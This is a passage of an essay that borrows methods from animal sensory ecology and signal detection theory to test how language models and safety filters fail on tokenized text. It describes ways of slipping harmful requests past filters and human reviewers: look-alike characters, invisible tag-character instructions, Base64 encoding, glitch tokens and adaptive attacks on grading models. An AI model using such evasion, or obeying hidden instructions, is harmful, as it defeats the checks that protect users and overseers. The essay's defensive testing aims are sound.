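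Biologists who study animals in the wild often raise the threshold to 2, because conditions there are worse than in a laboratory. *The extent of rapid colour change in male agamid lizards* uses this value but acknowledges that it is arbitrary unless someone has measured the threshold. The two-receptor example above, at 2.07, is just over this threshold.

The model also fails when an animal does not process colour as the model assumes. For example, it does not apply to small targets that bees detect with their green receptors alone. Calculations from mantis shrimps' receptors predicted much finer discrimination than the animals achieved. Simulations in *Color vision models* (Gawryszewski, 2018) showed that several popular models can give spurious results in common measuring conditions.

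The model predicts only whether an animal can tell two colours apart. A ΔS of 10 does not mean that the two colours look ten times as different as a pair at the threshold. Hempel de Ibarra and colleagues point out that researchers often treat ΔS as a measure of perceived difference without saying what behaviour would correspond to it.

### Private signals

Because species differ in their senses, an animal can sometimes signal to its own kind without alerting others. Biologists call this a private signal. To demonstrate one, they have to show that the intended receiver responds to it and that another relevant animal, usually a predator, does not.

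Mantis shrimps meet the first requirement. Light is polarized when its waves vibrate mainly in one direction, and some mantis shrimp species have body parts that reflect polarized light. In experiments by How, Porter and colleagues, three species were significantly more likely to respond to horizontally polarized stimuli than to vertically polarized ones. People can barely detect polarization, but a predator on the reef may be able to see it, so the signal may not be private.

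In a 2003 study of swordtails, which are small freshwater fish, Molly Cummings, Gil Rosenthal and Michael Ryan tested both females and predators. Males of one species have markings that reflect ultraviolet light. The markings made them more attractive to females but not to the Mexican tetra, the swordtails' main predator. The tetra is less sensitive to ultraviolet, though not necessarily blind to it, so it may still see the markings to some degree.

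### Mimics and predators

Other species exploit an animal's senses by producing a signal it already responds to. The early spider orchid needs male bees to carry its pollen but offers them no nectar. In 1999 Florian Schiestl and colleagues reported how it attracts them. They recorded from the antennae of male bees to find out which chemicals in the flower's scent the bees could detect. Female bees produce the same chemicals in similar proportions, and a synthetic copy of the scent was enough to make males try to mate with a dummy.

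Bolas spiders use the same kind of deception to catch food. They hunt with a drop of glue on a thread and catch mostly male moths. In 1987 Mark Stowe, James Tumlinson and Robert Heath analysed the chemicals that one species gave off while hunting and identified three compounds common in the scents female moths use to attract mates.

A predator can also benefit from what its prey can't sense. A tiger looks orange to people, but *Through an animal's eye* describes it as grass-coloured to the hoofed animals it hunts, which have no separate receptor for red. The picture illustrating this was made with software that simulates human colour blindness. The picture shows what colour information the prey lack, but only an experiment with the prey could show how often they fail to notice a tiger.

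## What the cases share, and how the biologists' methods could organise testing

Bees confuse red with black because they have no receptor for red. Mantis shrimps confuse similar colours even though they have twelve types of receptor. A test that recorded only the animals' wrong choices would not distinguish these two failures. The seven language model failures pose the same problem, because a wrong answer or a missed warning can have several causes.

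### Five causes

The input may not contain the information directly, as when a token ID stands for a word without listing its letters. The model may never have learned the input it receives. It may hold the information internally but not use it in the answer. It may read the text correctly but have had no safety training on text in that form. Finally, one reader may receive input that another does not.

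| Case | Main cause | Role of tokenization |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens | Never learned | Large: the vocabulary has an entry that the training text rarely or never used |
| Counting letters | Not given directly, and present but unused | Partial: tokens hide the letters, but models that receive letters also miscount |
| Unusual splits | Never learned | Large: only the token IDs change |
| Invisible and look-alike characters | Received by one reader and not another | Small: the bytes already differ, though unfamiliar tokens make words harder to recognise |
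| Base64 and ciphers | Read but outside safety training | Small: the tokenizer affects how easily a model or filter can read a code |
| Filter and model with different tokenizers | Received by one reader and not another | Large for the mismatch, uncertain for the attacks that get through |
| Models that read bytes or images | Present but unused, and for images also received by one reader and not another | None on the input side |

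Tokenization fully explains only why the letters are hidden. It partly explains unlearned inputs, but the choice of training text matters too, because an unusual token does no harm if it appears often enough in training. It also explains why two programs receive different IDs for the same text, but not why a person can't see a zero-width space. It plays little part in the other two causes, since a byte model can have the letters and fail to use them, and a developer can leave Base64 out of any model's safety training.

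Researchers can measure the role of tokenization most directly by changing the token IDs but not the characters. GlitchPatch repaired most glitch tokens this way, whereas giving each letter its own token removed only about a fifth of one model's letter-counting errors.

A single failure can also have several causes. A filter may miss a word containing a zero-width space because its training text never included that token sequence, while a human reviewer misses the space because the screen doesn't show it. Retraining the filter would fix only the first problem.

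### Earlier borrowings from animal research

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) have already proposed testing language models the way biologists test animals. In *Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations*, they take five principles from research on how animals learn and reason. According to a submission draft of the paper, a researcher should try to disprove the favoured explanation, vary the stimuli, study the different ways a subject fails, distinguish behaviour from the mechanism behind it, and adapt the test to the subject.

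Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, apply similar reasoning to tokenization, warning that a poor test can hide an ability as easily as exaggerate one. Early studies concluded that dogs could not keep track of a hidden object, but later research found that the test container had distracted them. In their example for language models, a model that can add may still get 100100100 + 999999 wrong because of how its tokenizer groups the digits.

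These papers are mostly about reasoning. Other researchers have borrowed from psychophysics, which measures how responses depend on the strength of a stimulus. Nobody seems to have published a test sequence for tokenization based on sensory ecology, so the following sequence is a proposal. Whether it would find causes faster than ordinary debugging is unknown.

| Test | Counterpart in biology | Question it answers |
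|---|---|---|
| Audit the vocabulary | Recordings from receptors | What does the model receive? |
| Vary one property and plot accuracy | Thresholds | How large a change causes failure? |
| Remove other cues | Von Frisch's grey cards | Is that property really the reason? |
| Compare probes with behaviour | The mantis shrimp's receptors and choices | Is the information missing or unused? |
| Chart what each reader detects | Private signals | Who can notice the text? |
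| Repeat on real traffic | Field studies | Does the result hold in normal use? |

### Receptors, thresholds and grey cards

Suppose a company wants to know how well its chatbot and safety filter handle Cyrillic look-alikes. It first checks whether either tokenizer normalizes the look-alikes, how many tokens the altered words take in each, and whether any of those tokens are under-trained.

This audit is much easier than recording from a bee's eye, but it usually settles less. An animal can't see light that none of its receptors absorb, whereas a model can learn about letters that its token IDs don't list. The exception is a tokenizer that discards a difference completely. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) assumes that an agent's behaviour depends on a stimulus only through its "percept":

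β(x) = E(P(x))

P turns the stimulus x into a percept, and E turns the percept into behaviour. If P turns two stimuli into the same percept, the behaviour must also be the same. So once the audit shows that a tokenizer converts everything to lowercase, the company doesn't need to test further whether capitals affect behaviour. The paper counts the random seed used in sampling as part of the stimulus, so chance variation doesn't break the rule.

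Next, the company replaces 0, 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent of the letters and plots accuracy at each level. Testing only at 20 percent would not show whether accuracy declines gradually or drops sharply at some point.

Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, plotted such curves for models that process images. They showed the models visual noise at many levels of contrast and asked whether it contained a pattern. They then fitted the share of "yes" answers with the curve

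P(c) = 1 − e^(−(c/α)^β)

where c is the contrast, α sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which P is 50 percent, or α · (ln 2)^(1/β). If α is 0.2 and β is 2, it is about 0.17. The researchers report that the thresholds predicted how well the models handled filtered and adversarial images, which is what a robustness test needs. But the results also depended on the wording of the question. They used 25 wordings, and some models gave quite different answers to the same image.

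If accuracy falls as the company adds look-alikes, the cause may be that they make the token sequence longer, so the company also needs to test ordinary text of about the same token length. Another control replaces the same letters with wrong Latin ones. If accuracy falls just as much, the filter has a general problem with misspellings.

Documents matched on one property can still differ on another. For the hardest task in SyntaxBench, Larni and colleagues gave their English and random documents similar numbers of words, but the random documents averaged 3,593 characters and the English ones 2,128. Any difference in accuracy between the two could therefore come from length in characters.

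Access to code is another cue to control, so the company should test the chatbot with and without a tool for running programs.

The number of examples also matters. The draft by Rane and colleagues cites an experiment in which pigeons had to choose a picture that matched a sample. With 24 pictures the pigeons memorised the answers, but with as many as 768 they learned a general rule. A model may likewise have memorised the answer to the strawberry question without learning to count letters.

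### Probes, private signals and real traffic

If the filter still fails after these controls, the company can train a probe on the filter's internal numbers. If the probe detects harmful requests that the filter doesn't block, the information may be present but unused. If both fail, the information may be missing, or the probe may be too simple to find it. The probe needs its own controls, because properties such as length can produce a false result, as they probably did for Llama Guard.

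Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, found a mismatch similar to the mantis shrimp's. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the internal representations of quantities, durations and distances followed a roughly logarithmic scale, on which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. The scale was similar in both models, although Llama's tokenizer gave 25 of the 26 test numbers a single token and Mistral's split all 26. Yet both models performed at chance when comparing durations or distances. Llama could tell apart quantities that differed by about 20 percent, which is within the human range, but Mistral did not show this pattern.

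Cacioli also changed the internal numbers to see whether the answers changed. In early layers, a change along the scale had 4.1 times as much effect as a change in a random direction. In later layers, where the scale was clearest, the ratio was only 1.2. A probe on those later layers would have found information that had little influence on the answer. Biologists can rarely intervene so precisely in an animal's nervous system, so this test is easier to run on models.

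The next step is to find out which readers can notice the altered text. The company has to test the model, its filter and a human reviewer separately, as biologists do with the different animals that might detect a private signal.

| Text | Model | Filter | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word with a Cyrillic look-alike | Often recognises it | May miss it | Sees an ordinary word |
| Instruction in tag characters | Sometimes decodes it | Depends on how the software cleans the text | Sees nothing |
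| Request in Base64 | Often decodes it | Often misses it | Sees a code but not its meaning |
| Word that is a glitch token | May misread it | Depends on its vocabulary | Reads it normally |
| Ordinary word in an unusual split | Usually recognises it | Receives its own split if it reads text | Sees no difference |

A real chart would contain measured rates instead of these rough entries. All three readers would have to receive the same texts, or the company could not tell whether the filter and the reviewer miss the same ones. The most serious result would be harmful text that the model acts on and neither the filter nor the reviewer detects.

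Laboratory results may not hold elsewhere. Mantis shrimps did worse after a period in captivity, and a chatbot may behave differently in a long conversation, with tools and a company's instructions. *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) argues that AI agents should be tested together with their environment. The company should therefore repeat its tests on samples of real traffic, which include messages from customers who mix Russian and English.

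Real traffic also contains few harmful requests, so most of the requests a filter flags can be harmless even if it catches most harmful ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter flags 90 percent of harmful requests and 20 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags 90 harmful ones and 19,980 harmless ones, so only about one flagged request in 223 is harmful.

### Sensitivity and criterion

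Accuracy alone does not show why a filter or model fails. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, compared two models on a benchmark that tests decisions about when to use a tool. The models had almost identical balanced accuracies (0.65 and 0.64), but one rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while the other used it most of the time, including when it shouldn't have.

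Signal detection theory separates these problems. It assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence, and that an observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. For a safety filter, a hit is a harmful request that it flags, and a false alarm is a harmless request that it flags. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(20%) is −0.84. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the evidence separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the filter needs before it flags a request. *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* uses the same formulas for bees choosing between rewarded and punished stimuli.

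Suppose the company's filter has the following results on plain text, and two kinds of altered text both reduce its hits to 60 percent.

| Text | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Altered with look-alikes | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Altered with invisible characters | 60% | 2% | 2.31 | 0.90 |

Hit rates alone would not show the difference between the two alterations. With look-alikes, d′ falls by almost half, so the filter is much worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. With invisible characters, the filter separates the two kinds of request about as well as before, because d′ is nearly unchanged, but it flags fewer of both.

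The two kinds of text therefore need different remedies. The company could restore the 90 percent hit rate on either kind by lowering the filter's threshold. The false-alarm rate would then be about 15 percent for text with invisible characters, slightly lower than on plain text, but about 57 percent for text with look-alikes, which would make the filter useless. For look-alikes, the company has to restore the missing information, for example by normalizing the letters before the filter reads them or by training the filter on altered text.

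For look-alikes, c rises too, although the unchanged false-alarm rate shows that the filter's threshold hasn't moved. It rises because c measures the threshold from the midpoint between harmful and harmless requests, and that midpoint shifts when harmful requests look more like harmless ones.

Chance could explain the rise in d′ for invisible characters. If each test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, the rise from 2.12 to 2.31 would be about half a standard error, while the fall to 1.10 would be about 3.5 standard errors.

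The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for harmful and harmless requests. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested the equivalent assumption for right and wrong answers to factual questions, using three models and 168,000 trials, and found that it failed in all 42 conditions. Equal variation would give a slope of 1 when z(H) is plotted against z(F) across thresholds, but most of the slopes were between 0.5 and 0.9.

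On a line with a slope below 1, raising the threshold increases d′ even if the observer's ability hasn't changed. In the company's example, the results for plain text and for invisible characters would lie on a single line with a slope of 0.85. If the slope were 0.6, however, raising the threshold alone would have left a hit rate of 71 percent instead of 60, so the filter would have lost some sensitivity. The company should therefore measure hits and false alarms at several thresholds, which is easy if the filter produces a score.

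### What signal detection has found in language models

Many developers try to make a model safer by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested this on 13 models, counting a refusal as a "yes" response. Prompts that were more explicit and also told the model what to do if it was unsure mostly made the models refuse more requests, both safe and unsafe. The average c fell from 0.506 to 0.363, while the average d′ rose only from 2.36 to 2.41. A model with exactly these averages would go from refusing 75 percent of unsafe requests and 4.6 percent of safe ones to refusing 80 percent and 5.8 percent.

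The three strongest models in that study, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered only 28 to 30 different requests each, so the evidence for them is much weaker. The study also relied on an automated judge to identify refusals. The judge sorted responses into six types, and one human rater who checked 105 responses from these three models agreed with it 68.6 percent of the time.

Dong and colleagues used a scale on which a fixed rule determines the right answer. Their questions describe a situation, such as a very dry room, and ask whether using a certain tool would be wise. The rule calculates how much the tool would help, u, from −3 to 3, and the researchers fitted each model's answers with

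P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(u − τ)))

The slope a represents sensitivity, and τ, the point where the curve crosses 50 percent, represents the criterion. Most models had a positive τ, so they said "yes" too rarely. Reversing the question, so that "no" meant using the tool, showed that four of the 16 models tested this way mainly preferred the word "no". A yes-or-no test of a filter or model should also reverse the question. A preference for one answer could also affect the image thresholds of Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, because their curve has no term for a model that says "yes" to a blank image.

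The same study supports using different remedies for the two problems. Dong and colleagues shifted the criterion by adjusting a model's internal numbers, with no significant change in sensitivity. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity but also shifted the criterion.

A model can also do worse than chance. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports a pilot test in which four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. None labelled more than 16 percent of the AI messages as AI. Claude Opus 4.6 still tended to rate those messages higher than the human ones, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, so a lower criterion for answering "AI" would have improved its answers. GPT-5.4-mini tended to rate the human messages higher, with an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.34, and no change of criterion can correct that reversed order.

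### Checking the instrument

A faulty test can create the appearance of a blind spot or hide a real one. Clever Hans, a horse famous in the early 1900s for apparently doing arithmetic, was responding to unconscious cues from his owner. In tests of language models, the fault may be in the software that prepares the text.

*AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes errors of this kind in tools that search automatically for attacks. Many of these tools search for a sequence of token IDs, although a chatbot user can send only text. They check whether the IDs stay the same after being decoded and tokenized again, but they check the attacker's part separately from the text around it. In the toy vocabulary, "lo" and "w" both pass such a check. But the tokenizer merges them into "low" when they are adjacent, so no user could make the model receive lo|w by typing.

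The AdversariaLLM software tokenizes the whole conversation before it checks whether a candidate attack can be typed. In 3,000 runs with 750,000 candidates, it rejected 2 percent more candidates than existing tools did, and the extra rejections affected 94 percent of the runs. In some cases, up to 15 percent of the candidates that had passed the older check were impossible to type. Together with other corrections, such as fixing misplaced spaces and missing end-of-turn markers, the new check raised measured attack success by up to 28 percent on some models. The models, harmful requests and type of attack were the same, so the older software had made those models look safer than they were.

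An error could also make a model look less safe than it is. If a tool sends impossible IDs straight to an open model, it may record a successful attack that no chatbot user could carry out.

Even the way software groups prompts can change a model's answers. When a widely used library processed prompts of different lengths together, only 19 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's 256-token answers matched those it gave when each prompt was run alone. With AdversariaLLM's code, 71 percent matched. A tester who ran plain text in one group and altered text in another might mistake an effect of the grouping for an effect of the alteration.

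A company can catch many such errors before it starts testing. It can run the same prompt once alone and once with other prompts, then compare the answers. It can include a known glitch token that should cause a failure and an ordinary word that should not. It should also save every token ID the model receives, including those for the markers between messages, because some conversation templates insert the current date, which changes the input from day to day.

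### Objections

A developer can print a tokenizer's whole vocabulary, but this doesn't reveal what the model has learned from its input, so methods designed for animals whose senses are unknown can still help. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, yet one has four times as many confirmed under-trained tokens as the other. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) still lists the link between tokenizers and robustness to altered text as an open problem. Similarly, recordings from bees' receptors did not reveal that bees can't see the colour of small targets.

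Models may also be too different from animals for the comparison to help. Rane and colleagues answer in their draft that researchers have used the same methods on very different species. That is a reasonable defence of the controls, which any experiment needs if its subject could use length or some other unintended cue, but a poor reason to expect a model to work like a bee. Many of the proposed tests are good practice in any field, and biology mainly contributes well-studied examples of what goes wrong without them.

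New releases are a bigger practical problem, because a developer can replace a model within months, whereas a honeybee's eyes stay much the same for decades. Dong and colleagues tested two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters and found criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, on opposite sides of the correct value. Laubrock found that training base models to be assistants lowered sensitivity on average when models judged who had written a text, but fixed several models' answers about whether negated statements were true. A result for one release or task is therefore weak evidence about another.

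The company would have to automate its tests and repeat them for every release, but an audit of how text splits into tokens stays valid until the tokenizer changes. OpenAI, for example, used the same vocabulary for GPT-4o and GPT-5. However, the set of under-trained tokens can change with each model.

Attackers adapt much faster than predators do, and they look for the worst case. Thresholds usually come from tests with random or regular changes, which can make a model seem more robust than it is. Random splits did far less damage than splits that researchers chose to cause wrong answers. Likewise, d′ measures performance only on the requests in the test, and an attacker can write different ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports an adaptive attack that succeeded up to 73.8 percent of the time against models that grade other models'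 answers.

The proposed sequence can therefore find the cause of a known weakness, but it can't certify that a system is safe. The company still needs people and software to attack the repaired system, and it should record how much the attackers knew. Leong distinguishes attackers by whether they know which second classifier checks for disagreement and whether they can access its weights. The attack stalled in Leong's hardest test, but Leong warns that this result applies only to one search method and one objective.

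The word "perception" may also suggest that a model has experiences. The risk is real because Uexküll meant more by "Umwelt" than the signals an animal can detect. According to Feiten's *Jakob von Uexküll's Concept of Umwelt*, he thought the process that produces subjective experience also produces the objects in an animal's world and the space around them. Applying the term to a language model without qualification would imply that the model has subjective experience, which none of these tests can measure.

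The methods don't require that claim. Cacioli describes the use of signal detection theory for language models as "functional, not literal", and researchers have also applied the theory to medical diagnosis. In a draft, Rane and colleagues recommend calling behaviour "functional" when it resembles an ability but its mechanism is unknown. Part of Uexküll's idea, that what an animal can do helps to determine its world, applies to models without implying that they have experiences. Some models follow hidden instructions far more often when they can run code, so a description of what a model can detect should also list its tools.
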